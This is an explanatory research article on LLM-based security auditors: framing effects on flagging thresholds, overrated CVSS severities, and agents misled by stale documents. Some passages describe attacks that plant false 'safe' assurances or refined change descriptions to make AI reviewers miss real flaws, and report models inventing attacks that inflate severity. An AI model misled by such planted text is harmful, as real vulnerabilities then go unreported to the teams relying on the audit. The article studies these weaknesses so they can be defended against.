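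The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on factual questions with three models and found unequal widths in all of them. If the widths differ, d' can change when only the threshold has moved. Cacioli measured the inequality with a slope, which is 1 when the widths are equal, and found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, a threshold shift that raises the false positive rate from 30 to 45 percent would lower d' by about 0.16, even with no change in skill. A small change in d' is therefore weak evidence that skill has changed.

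### When flagging more is reasonable

A change in willingness to report can be justified. If a decent scanner has already marked a function vulnerable, the function is more likely to be flawed. A reviewer who can't be certain should then flag it on less evidence, although this also means flagging more sound code.

Shahriar and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that closer inspection of sound code would find nothing, so false positives should not rise, and that a principal engineer's authorship doesn't remove a flaw the model can otherwise detect. This is a good answer to the idea that the models inspected the code more closely, but it is weaker against the idea that they sensibly adjusted their threshold for reporting, because a lower threshold raises both the true and false positive rates.

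Other results suggest that the models are not adjusting sensibly to context. An author's record on efficiency is weak evidence about security, yet it shifted Llama 3.3's results by 46 points, more than the security engineer's reputation did. The reversals in GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 are also hard to explain as sensible adjustments, since an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" is hardly a reason to flag less often.

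A model may shift its criterion in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a test in which models judged whether an AI had written a text. Raising the share of AI-written texts stated in the instructions from 20 to 80 percent moved the criterion towards the answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Across all 72, c moved by 1.19 on average and d' by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models gave the stated share too little weight. Afterwards, five of the six model families gave it too much. A threat model that describes flaws as common could likewise move an auditor's criterion too far, though nobody has tested that on code.

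In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) describe a case in which a changed threshold helped. Three models checked worked solutions to mathematics problems. They raised fewer false alarms when the conversation already contained a completed check and repair of a different solution than when it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length. This happened in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The criterion (c) moved towards flagging less in all 15, and d' didn't change reliably in any. The test was half as sensitive to changes in d' as to changes in c, so it could have missed a small improvement in detection.

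With the main wording, the false positive rate fell by 2.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the model, and the detection rate by only 0.3 to 1.6. The researchers read 50 of one model's original false alarms and found that 41 were simply wrong, so the models had been flagging too much and flagging less improved their results. The same change would have hurt a model that already flagged too little. Pipelines that check several findings in one conversation could produce this shift by accident. GitHub's auditor avoids it at one stage, because its checking task starts without the earlier conversation.

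### From single functions to whole systems

The models Shahriar and colleagues tested had very little skill to begin with. Under the neutral instruction, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 91.3 percent of the flawed functions and 90.8 percent of the sound ones, a d' of 0.03. A model that flags both kinds about equally often will have precision near 50 percent on a balanced set at any threshold, so the flat precision is less informative than it looks. The experiment shows that a few words can move a threshold a long way, but it is a poor test of how context affects an auditor that can already tell flawed code from sound code.

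The task was difficult partly because a single function often lacks the evidence needed for a verdict. The models also had to answer in one turn, without opening another file or testing an attack. They had to give the verdict before the explanation and write nothing else. The researchers accept that the ten-word limit may have constrained the models' reasoning.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment suggests that more reasoning would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. When two of their models reasoned at length before answering, false alarm rates fell from 19 and 23 percent to about 6 percent each. The earlier check and repair then lowered those rates by a little over one percentage point, or nearly a fifth of the remaining false alarms. Here too, the criterion shifted without a change in d'. It is unknown whether the same holds for an auditor that can search a repository.

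The contexts also contained no facts about how the code works or whom the system trusts. Knowing an author's job title doesn't help a model work out whether a caller checks for an empty argument, so these sentences could have done little to improve its skill at detection. The repository summaries in *Antaeus* did contain such facts, and there detection of known flaws rose without a matching rise in other findings. The two experiments are compatible if informative context can improve skill at detection and almost any context can change willingness to report.

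### The opening line of a threat model

A threat model contains both kinds of text. Its list of trusted users and possible attackers is information, but its opening line often does little more than set the tone. The invoice service's threat model could begin in either of these ways:

> Assume a determined attacker and find the weaknesses in this service.
>
> Confirm that this service complies with the security requirements.

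None of the experiments tested opening lines like these in a full threat model, so their effect has to be inferred. The nearest evidence is the second pair of framing instructions. Compared with the neutral instruction, asking the auditor to identify violations raised the detection rate by 16.1 points on average, and asking it to verify that code follows guidelines lowered the rate by 3.5. The first opening would probably lead an auditor to report more real flaws and more false ones, and the second to report fewer of both. The extra reports can be nearly useless for telling flawed code from sound code. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to identify violations, it flagged 92 percent of the flawed functions and 92 percent of the sound ones.

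A sentence about saving developers' time could lower detection more than the word "confirm" did. The sentence, which said that recognising safe code prevents delays, lowered detection by 25 points on average. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, suspects a related problem with Claude Opus 4.8. In CodeRabbit's own tests, the model reported 29 critical findings, compared with 35 for the company's existing system. The company's working explanation is that the model follows cautious instructions such as "only report high-severity issues" more literally than earlier models did. It has not published a controlled comparison of instruction wordings.

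An opening line can carry information as well as tone. In "Assume a determined attacker with a customer account", the words "with a customer account" specify the attacker's access, which could help the auditor recognise that flaw C matters and flaw B does not. The word "determined" gives the auditor nothing to check in the code, so any change it causes is more likely to be in the auditor's willingness to report.

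## Why are severity ratings often too high, and which facts correct them?

The access an attacker starts with also affects how serious a flaw is, so an auditor that assumes too much access will rate the flaw too high. Some evidence for this comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic uses to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. By 22 May 2026, 27 of its published findings had CVE numbers. Echo, a software supply chain security company, compared the model's severity ratings for these findings with later ratings from maintainers and other CVSS scorers. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, the model rated 13 of the 27 too high and one too low.

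| Severity | Mythos Preview's ratings | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Only one of the eight Critical ratings held up. Echo argues more broadly, according to Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster*, that companies now struggle less with finding flaws than with deciding which ones matter and fixing them. That argument suits Echo's business, so the three cases that Help Net Security names are worth checking against the published advisories.

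### Temporal, MinIO and jq

Temporal Server runs long-lasting jobs called workflows and keeps them in separate namespaces so that different teams or customers can share the same servers. One part of the server checked the ID of a user's namespace but then acted on a namespace name that the user supplied. A user could therefore delete workflows in someone else's namespace. Mythos Preview rated this Critical, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3, which is Low.

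According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, an attacker needs write permission in some namespace on the same servers and has to know or guess the IDs of the victim's workflows. The attack also requires the server's internal components to have rights across namespaces.

Help Net Security writes that the attacker's namespace must already hold a privileged internal credential, which makes the attacker sound like an insider. But according to the advisory, the credential belongs to the server's own worker process, which the attacker tricks into using it. Mythos Preview did find the credential's rights, and its report, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), notes that an internal component grants administrator rights unconditionally. The model had only read the code, without running an attack, and the report does not mention the workflow IDs or the write permission. The report's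 main omissions were the attacker's starting position and how far the damage can spread.

MinIO can store files across several servers. One of its internal functions accepted file paths containing "../", which let a caller read files outside MinIO's storage folders. Vulners lists this flaw as rated Critical by Claude, High by an outside security firm and Medium by the maintainer. According to GitHub's *MinIO vulnerable to Path Traversal via msgpack Body in `ReadMultiple` Storage-REST Endpoint* (2026), the caller needs a token signed with the root password that all the servers share. Anyone with that password already has the highest rights in MinIO, so the flaw only lets them read other files on the server. They cannot change anything through it, and single-server installations are not affected.

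The case that Echo counts as too low is less clear, because whether Claude underrated the flaw depends on whose rating is treated as correct. The command-line tool jq can write past the end of a buffer when it joins strings totaling more than two billion bytes. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-EBDTPNVH · jq* (2026), Claude and the security firm Trail of Bits both rate this flaw Medium. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-32316* (2026) gives it a score of 8.2 (High) but also lists Red Hat's rating of Moderate.

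The downgrades have the same problem. Temporal's makers scored their own product, and NVD has not added a score. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may prefer a low score. Temporal's hosted service had the flaw too, so the attacker there could have been another customer. Some reviewers might therefore consider Temporal's score of 2.3 too low. The preconditions are better evidence than the scores because anyone can check them against the code, and they support a rating well below Critical for both Temporal and MinIO.

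Documentation can also show that a finding is not a vulnerability. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote on daniel.haxx.se that a Mythos scan had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one and rated it Low. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already explains to programmers, and the last was an ordinary bug.

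### Why outside reviewers agree more often

Anthropic reports far more agreement on severity ratings than Echo does. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert contractors gave 89 percent of 198 findings exactly the same rating as Claude did, and 98 percent a rating within one level. In Echo's sample, only 13 of 27 ratings (48 percent) matched.

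A larger comparison appears on the disclosure dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains. For each finding it has reported, the dashboard lists the ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, where they exist. Claude's rating dates from its first analysis, before any outside review, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). On 2 November, Claude and the firms agreed exactly on 88.0 percent of 1,868 findings:

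| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated lower | Firm rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

The firms lowered 44 percent of Claude's Critical ratings, a problem that the overall agreement rate doesn't show. Critical is the highest rating, so it can only be lowered, but Claude made the opposite error much less often. It underrated only 19 of the 189 findings that the firms rated Critical. The overall rate is high mainly because the firms rated most findings High. Rating every finding High would have matched the firms 65 percent of the time.

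Selection probably also raises the agreement. The dashboard's comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The firms have confirmed 6,009 findings as real, more than three times as many as the comparison includes. Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so a finding that a firm lowers to Medium or Low is less likely to appear in the comparison.

By May 2026, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Claude rated High or Critical, and 1,587 were real, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. TechRadar reports that the reviewers confirmed 62.4 percent of the 1,752 as High or Critical. They therefore lowered about 490 real findings, or 31 percent of the real ones, to Medium or Low. On the November dashboard, the firms lowered only 57 of 1,430 such findings, or 4 percent. Newer models and different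 reviewers may account for part of the gap, but a change this large would be surprising without selection.

Echo's sample is also selective, because it contains only findings that had received a CVE number by May. Echo mostly compares Claude's ratings with those of maintainers, and MinIO's maintainers chose a lower rating than the outside firm did. So neither 48 nor 88 percent is a general accuracy rate. In both sources, though, ratings that were too high outnumbered those that were too low, by 13 to 1 in Echo's sample and by 169 to 56 on the dashboard.

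Anthropic says severity ratings are often too high because maintainers often have their own severity rules, which the outside firms take into account but Claude cannot see when it rates a finding. This fits how Carlini and colleagues ran their search, since they told the model little more than to find a vulnerability in the program and gave it no threat model. But neither Anthropic nor Echo reports giving Claude the missing rules and having it re-rate the same findings, so it is unclear how many of the high ratings those rules would correct.

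### What one fact does to a score

The CVSS equations at least show how much a single fact can matter. In version 3.1, a scorer answers eight questions about a flaw and records the answers in a line of abbreviations called a vector:

- Attack vector (AV): can the attacker reach the flaw over a network (N), or only from somewhere closer?
- Attack complexity (AC): does the attack work reliably (L), or does it need special conditions (H)?
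- Privileges required (PR): does the attacker need no account (N), an ordinary one (L) or an administrator's (H)?
- User interaction (UI): does a victim have to do something (R) or not (N)?
- Scope (S): does the damage stay within what the flawed component's security authority controls (U), or go beyond it (C)?
- Confidentiality, integrity and availability (C, I, A): is the loss of secrecy, correctness or service high (H), low (L) or nonexistent (N)?

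Each answer has a fixed weight. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combine the weights as follows when the scope is unchanged:

> Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
>
> Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
>
> Base score = Exploitability + Impact, up to 10, rounded up to one decimal place

The weight for privileges is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, 0.62 if they need an ordinary account and 0.27 if they need an administrator's account. A high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability has a weight of 0.56, a low loss 0.22 and no loss 0.

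In the invoice service, flaw B, the command injection in the administrators' tool, needs no score, because administrators may run any command. Suppose instead that the policy lets administrators manage invoices but not run commands. B's score then depends on who can call the tool and what the added command can do:

| Facts about flaw B | Vector | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
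| Anyone can call the tool, and the command has full control of the server | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | 3.887 | 5.873 | 9.8 (Critical) |
| Only administrators can call the tool | AV:N/AC:L/PR:H/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | 1.235 | 5.873 | 7.2 (High) |
| Only administrators can call the tool, and the command can read a few log lines but change nothing | AV:N/AC:L/PR:H/UI:N/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N | 1.235 | 1.412 | 2.7 (Low) |

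The faulty line of code is the same in all three rows, so an auditor that sees only this line cannot tell which row applies. The first missing fact is in the login code or the architecture document, and the second is in the settings of the account that runs the tool.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-42600* gives the MinIO flaw a base score of 4.9 on the older scale, which is Medium. That score matches a flaw that requires the highest privileges and exposes data without changing it. Changing either fact could make the rating High. The score would be 7.5 if the attacker needed no password, or 7.2 if the attacker needed one but gained full control.

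The version of the scale can also change the rating. Temporal's score of 2.3, which is Low, comes from CVSS version 4.0. The same judgements in version 3.1 give 4.2, or 4.9 if the victim's namespace counts as a separate security authority, and both of those scores are Medium. Part of the fall from Critical to Low therefore comes from the newer version of the scale, not from any fact about the flaw.

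### Three ways to overrate a flaw

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested how well language models rate the severity of flaws from written reports. They used 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding vulnerabilities. For each report, the researcher and the software's vendor had agreed on a CVSS vector. Eight models rated the reports, each with up to four versions of the instructions. The models were fairly old, none newer than early 2025.

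At best, 49.58 percent of the reports were rated correctly, only ten points better than always answering Medium. Training one small model on other reports raised its accuracy to 56.25 percent, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports. Every combination of model and instructions overrated at least 45 percent of the reports, and one overrated 91 percent. When the instructions included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports. The mix of reports does not explain the upward errors, because it contained more Critical reports, which a model cannot overrate, than Low ones.

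These models read reports instead of searching code, but the result matters for auditors because in many pipelines one agent rates a finding that another wrote up. On Huntr, the writers also had a reason to exaggerate, since bounties usually pay more for more serious flaws.

Feng and colleagues suggest that low severity ratings are difficult to assign because they require evidence that nothing worse can happen, while one plausible attack is enough to justify a high rating. Reports rarely include that evidence, but system context can supply it, for example the fact that the account running the administrators' tool can read only one log file.

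To find out what went wrong, the researchers studied the models' explanations for four reports and identified three confusions.

The models rated possible damage as if the report had shown it. In one report, an attacker could overwrite files on a server, and the writer added that the attacker could use this to plant login keys. The agreed vector rates the loss of confidentiality as none, because the flaw itself reveals no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated it as high, on the grounds that the attacker might take over the server and then read its files. The equivalent mistake for flaw B would be to count the full control an attacker might gain if the few log lines contained a password. That would raise the score from 2.7 to 7.2.

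The models also treated severe damage as a change in scope. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The scope is unchanged because Word and those files are under the same security authority, but all eight models answered that it had changed. The same mistake would raise flaw B's score from 7.2 (High) to 9.1 (Critical). A newer model got the Word example right, though it may have memorized the answer from the specification.

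Finally, the models assumed the worst case when a fact was unknown. They often flagged a report as incomplete and then rated it higher. If the documents don't state who can call the administrators' tool, an auditor that assumes anyone can will score B 9.8 instead of 7.2.

Assuming the worst case when facts are missing can be reasonable. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that NVD's own analysts do this when a vendor withholds details. Feng and colleagues note that the CVSS user guide recommends a "reasonable worst case" for libraries, whose developers cannot know every program that will use them. But the final score does not show that an assumption was made. If an auditor reports 9.8 without marking the required privileges as unknown, its team sees an apparent emergency instead of a question to answer.

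The three confusions come from only four reports. The results on all 240 reports show that incorrect severity ratings tend to be too high, but they don't show how often each confusion causes the errors.

Some errors were in calculating the score rather than in judgement. Two models chose a vector that scores 10.0 but reported 9.8. A pipeline can prevent this by having the model choose the vector and ordinary software calculate the score.

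### Separating what happened from what might

Feng and colleagues also tried rewriting the same kind of report before a model rated it. A model sorted each report into fixed fields:

- the flawed component and the authority it runs under
- who controls the input and how it reaches the component
- what must be true before the attack works
- what the attacker gains, and what the demonstration actually did
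- any further consequences the writer claims, which do not count towards the score
- facts the report does not establish

The test used four reports and two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 without tools and Claude Opus 5.5 with a copy of the CVSS specification and software for calculations. In one report, a website let a logged-in user change the account's e-mail address without entering the password again. Given the original text, Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then request a new password by e-mail and take over the account, though the writer had never claimed this. Given the sorted version, it still mentioned a possible takeover but scored the flaw 4.2.

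It is hard to know whether 4.2 is an improvement, because it is closer to NVD's score of 3.5 but further from Huntr's agreed score of 8.1. The two published scores disagreed on three of the four reports. The right score here depends on whether the website sends password resets to a new address before the change has been confirmed from the old one. If it does, the takeover is a realistic next step; otherwise, the model invented it. Sorting the report cannot settle this, but it can show that someone needs to check how the website behaves.

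The fields also carry risks. The model gave a score of 2.4 to an earlier version of the same report, which stated that the writer had not claimed a takeover. A small change in the converter's wording had moved the result by almost two points. In the report about overwriting files, Haiku 5.5 rated the severity too low. It scored only the small file that the demonstration had created, because the sorted version did not establish that an attacker could overwrite existing files.

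Models filled in the fields for all four reports, so the test gives little evidence of how well people would do it. Four cases are also too few to estimate an average effect. The test does suggest that stronger models still need this kind of help. Opus 5.5 calculated every score correctly, but it was also good at inventing believable attacks.

### The product's score and the installation's score

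Whether local context should change a rating depends on which CVSS score the auditor is calculating. The scores discussed so far are base scores. FIRST defines the base metrics as the qualities of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and across users' environments. Environmental metrics cover what is specific to one user's environment, and can make the score higher or lower than the base score. A separate group of metrics covers things that change over time, such as whether attack code is available.

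Suppose that the administrators' tool is a product that many companies install. If the product's own code refuses anyone who is not an administrator, that restriction applies everywhere. It belongs in the base score, and B scores 7.2. The invoice company's firewall is different. It lets only the office network reach the tool, but another customer may have no such firewall. The company can record this in its environmental score by changing the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent", which lowers B to 6.8, or Medium:

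> AV:N/AC:L/PR:H/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H/**MAV:A**

The base score that the product's makers publish should stay at 7.2. If an auditor lowered it because one customer has a firewall, every other customer would receive a misleadingly low rating.

Local facts can also make a flaw more serious. According to the MinIO advisory, many installations run the software in a container as the root user. A container is meant to separate a program from the rest of the host machine, but in this setup an attacker can read files anywhere on the host. A company that runs MinIO this way could mark the scope as changed, which would raise the flaw's CVSS 3.1 score from 4.9 to 6.8.

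Environmental metrics also let a company state how much it depends on confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the third version of flaw B, where the command reads a few log lines, a high requirement for confidentiality would raise the score from 2.7 to 3.4, which is still Low.

This table sorts several facts that an auditor might find in its context:

| Fact in the context | May it change the base score? | May it change the environmental score? |
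|---|---|---|
| The product's code accepts requests only from administrators | Yes | Yes, through the base score |
| This company's firewall blocks outside connections | No | Yes |
| This company runs the product as root | No | Yes, upwards |
| The flawed component is outside the scope of the audit | No | No |
| A senior engineer wrote the code | No | No |
| The company will replace the component next year | No | No |

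The planned replacement may still affect when the company fixes the flaw, which is a question of priority. Lowering the severity rating for that reason would understate how dangerous the flaw is until the replacement happens.

Most teams that audit their own service have only one installation to consider, so the environmental score is more useful than the base score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as the worst case for any system and recommends adding local information to them. An auditor that has read the architecture document can do this, but it should apply each fact only once. If the vector already records that the attack requires an administrator's account, the fact that administrators are trusted is not a reason to lower the score again.

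The two scores also make disagreements easier to settle. A maintainer who rates a flaw 7.2 and a customer who rates it 6.8 may agree on everything about the code. If both publish their vectors, they can see that they differ only on the attack vector, and the customer can check whether the firewall blocks outside connections. If they published only High or Medium, they would have nothing to check, and nobody would know that the lower rating depended on a firewall rule that might not exist.

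## When does context hide a real flaw?

An auditor can dismiss or underrate a real flaw because it believes in a protection that does not exist. In the invoice service, flaw C is a missing ownership check in the customer interface. An auditor that wrongly believes the gateway checks ownership may close C because it expects the gateway to block the attack. Or it may report C as a missing but optional second layer of defence and rate it Low. C actually scores 6.5 (Medium) in CVSS 3.1, because anyone with an ordinary customer account can read every invoice.

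A mistake about exposure has a similar effect. If an auditor takes an internet-facing service for an internal one, it may change the attack vector in CVSS from "network" to "adjacent", which would lower a score of 9.8 (Critical) to 8.8 (High). The loss is greater in schemes that give exposure more weight. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, published by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, gives a sample formula for deciding what to fix first:

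> Risk score = 0.20 × (CVSS base score × 10) + 0.40 × asset score + 0.40 × threat score

The asset score is 100 for an internet-facing system with customer data and 25 for an internal one without sensitive data. Suppose flaw C is on a server of the first kind and has a threat score of 75, the value for flaws that AI agents can easily exploit. Its risk score is then 83. If an outdated inventory lists the server as internal and free of sensitive data, the score drops by 30 points to 53, a larger change than the 20 points that the entire CVSS scale can contribute. Czarniak recommends correcting such inventories with data from live scans.

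### False notes about a single function

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) is the most direct test of whether auditors notice false statements. Liu and Gao gave models individual C and C++ functions with notes from an analysis program they had built. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array, the notes listed what the function guarantees at that point and what it fails to guarantee.

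The functions came in pairs: a vulnerable version and the version after developers had fixed it. There were six conditions:

- no notes
- all of the program's notes, which were true
- only true notes about operations near the fix
- only true notes about other operations
- a false assurance, on the vulnerable version, that the missing check exists
- a false alarm, on the fixed version, that the added check is missing

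One vulnerable function checked that an index was not too large, but not that it was at least zero. The false assurance was that line 12 contained the second check. Line 12 was a return statement, so a model could refute the claim by reading that line.

The study covered 916 pairs and 16,572 audits, using eleven model configurations from four vendors. Unlike the models in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, these reasoned step by step before giving a verdict.

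True notes barely helped. Showing all of them changed accuracy by +0.02, or two percentage points (95% CI −0.03 to +0.07). To measure the effect of false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations. The first four configurations gave these results:

| Model | Flawed functions detected, true notes → false assurance | Fixed functions cleared, true notes → false alarm |
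|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The 11-point drop in deepseek-chat's detection rate was statistically significant, but the larger drop for deepseek-v4-pro was not, because it was measured on only 29 functions. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they significantly raised it in two of those four models.

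The comparison may overstate the harm from the false assurance itself. The true notes on a vulnerable function often pointed to the missing check, so a model given the false assurance also lacked that hint.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on its notes, because a model that flags nearly everything has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

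> Assurance shift = share judged safe with the false assurance − share judged safe with true notes
>
> Alarm shift = share judged vulnerable with the false alarm − share judged vulnerable with true notes
>
> Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The mean asymmetry across the seven further models was +0.16 (95% CI 0.10 to 0.24), which matched a written prediction, made before the models were run, that it would be positive. The assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06. Six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry. The exception, kimi-k2.6, flagged most functions whatever the notes contained.

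The negative alarm shift is hard to explain as a change in willingness to flag. If the alarm had only made the models more willing to flag code, they would have judged more of the fixed functions "vulnerable", but they judged fewer that way. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, the label "VULNERABLE" did usually lead to more flagging, but it named no operation, so the models had nothing specific to check.

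### Why assurances go unchecked

The models' written answers suggest an explanation. When an alarm says a guard is missing at a particular operation, the model looks for the guard, finds it and clears the function. When given an assurance that the guard is present, the model often repeats this as fact and moves on to the next operation. By an automatic count, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers and false assurances in 28 percent. The count misses some disputes, so both true rates are probably higher.

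In a separate test, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check every claim against the code. It refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms, and wrongly refuted only 2 percent of the true assurances. False assurances may still be somewhat harder to refute, because the model has to establish that a check is absent, whereas finding one check is enough to refute a false alarm. Across 57 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, deepseek-chat refuted every false assurance for 36 of the vulnerable functions and every false alarm for 48 of the fixed ones.

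An earlier trial with 30 pairs also fits this explanation. Without notes, deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs. With the notes as a checklist, it did so in only 5 or 6, because it judged more functions safe after working through the list.

People who use automated aids make similar mistakes, which psychologists call automation bias. Liu and Gao think the explanation fits the answers but is not proven. Models trained to agree with their users might also readily accept statements that shorten a task.

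A model's apparent immunity to false assurances can depend on the sample. In the first test, qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and its detection rate barely fell. On 300 new pairs, false assurances lowered its detection rate by 11 points.

An attacker who can add text to a project would therefore do better to claim that the code is safe than to warn of flaws. Liu and Gao cite Alexopoulos and colleagues, who hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review systems by repeatedly refining the descriptions attached to code changes. They also cite a test by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models, so this kind of attack does not always work.

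### Instructions and separate checks

The obvious remedy is to tell the auditor to be sceptical. Liu and Gao tried this and several other ways of presenting the same notes. The table shows how each changed deepseek-chat's detection rate when the notes contained false assurances:

| Remedy | Change in detection rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Tell the auditor to quote the code before relying on a note | +11, not significant |
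| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18; on new functions +8, not significant |
| Print the source line beside each note that cites it | No effect |
| Remove all assurances | No effect |
| Have the auditor reach a verdict first, then show the notes | +5 |
| Check claims in a separate call and withhold the refuted ones | +6 |
| Have the auditor reach a verdict first, then show it notes checked in a separate call | +6 |
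| Check claims in a separate call and show which ones the code refutes | +13; on new functions +12 |

Rewording looked like the best of the first four remedies, but Liu and Gao measured its 18-point gain on the same 83 functions they had used to choose it. On 66 new functions, the gain was no longer statistically significant. A team that tests several instructions on a small set of known flaws can easily fool itself in the same way.

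Printing the source line did not improve detection, even when the line contradicted the note beside it. Removing the assurances did not improve detection either, which suggests that some of the lost detection came from the missing hint. When the notes were true, removing the assurances also lowered detection by 10 points.

The separate check was the only remedy that still worked on new functions. Liu and Gao fixed their hypothesis in advance and ran the test once on 300 new pairs. When the notes contained false assurances, the check raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54 to 66 percent, and it did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. The rate for qwen-plus rose from 78 to 84 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant. The check doubles the number of model calls.

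Showing the auditor the refuted claims probably worked better than withholding them because a refuted assurance points to a specific problem. For example, an auditor that learns the code does not check for a negative index more or less knows what the flaw is.

### Protections the auditor cannot see

In this experiment, the models could refute every false assurance by reading the function they were given, but an architecture document often describes protections that are somewhere else. The function behind flaw C looks up an invoice without checking who owns it, and it would look the same if the gateway did check ownership. The separate check described above would label the false claim about the gateway "unclear" and still pass it to the auditor, marked as unconfirmed.

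An auditor that can search the whole repository could open the gateway's code and see that it checks only the login, though the results for single functions give some reason to doubt that it would look. The auditor may be unable to check the claim that the administrators' tool accepts connections only from the office network, because that rule may be in a firewall that another team manages. Liu and Gao expect models to rely more on assurances that are harder to refute, but they did not test this.

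It would help if the auditor at least listed what it had accepted without checking. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the model records its reasoning, including its assumptions, in a fixed format that software can check against the code. For flaw C, such a record could list the gateway's ownership check as an assumption. Software with access only to the customer interface could not confirm that assumption, but a reviewer would know which sentence the verdict depended on.

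### When the code and the document disagree

An agent may follow a document even after reading code that contradicts it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested this on agents that write software, using 40 small Python projects they built. Each project's instruction file asked for one convention while the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. When Claude Code and Codex CLI added a feature to each project, 90.1 percent of their choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file.

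Xu and Wu attribute this to the agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that malicious text hidden in that output cannot take control of the agent. An auditor with an architecture summary in its instructions also receives the code as tool output, so it might have the same problem, though nobody has tested this.

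Adding one sentence that gave the existing code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. The instructions in *Trusting the Tool* failed, but the auditors had a different task and often did not look at the line in question. The coding agents had to read the existing code to add their feature, so they only needed to know which source to follow.

In a security audit, a general rule of trusting the code over the stated context would hide some flaws. For example, the missing privilege check in the root of trust Caliptra is a flaw only because it violates the project's policy, so an auditor following that rule would not report it. A better rule is to use the code to determine whether a protection exists and the owners' policy to determine who may do what. An auditor would then check the claim "The gateway checks ownership" against the code, but treat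 "Customers may see only their own invoices" as policy and report any code that violates it.

### How often documents are wrong

Czarniak warns that corporate documentation is "frequently stale, contradictory, or incomplete", so an AI agent might rely on an outdated diagram and describe a secure path that no longer exists. The article gives no figures, but researchers have measured errors in a related kind of document.

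*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared the instruction files that developers write for coding agents with the code of 3,346 open-source projects. Only about 2.2 percent of the statements about file and folder locations were wrong. The instruction files were much less reliable about which parts of a system may use which others. Of 184 such rules, the researchers confirmed that 33 (18 percent) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One project banned a library from its business code, even though that code imported it in 107 places.

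Many of these rules seem to describe the architecture a team wanted. "Every customer request goes through the login gateway" could do the same, so an auditor should trust it less than a list of folders. The study did not cover security claims, so the 18 percent is not an error rate for architecture documents.

*LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) cites an analysis of about 15,000 architecture views, mostly diagrams, in which 75 percent were never updated. A view that was never updated can still be correct if the system has not changed, so this figure does not show how many were wrong.

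Developers seem to update file locations immediately or not at all. In the projects that Ghimire and Damian followed, developers fixed 61 percent of the outdated locations, mostly in the same change that moved the file. The rest had typically been wrong for about two months when the study ended.

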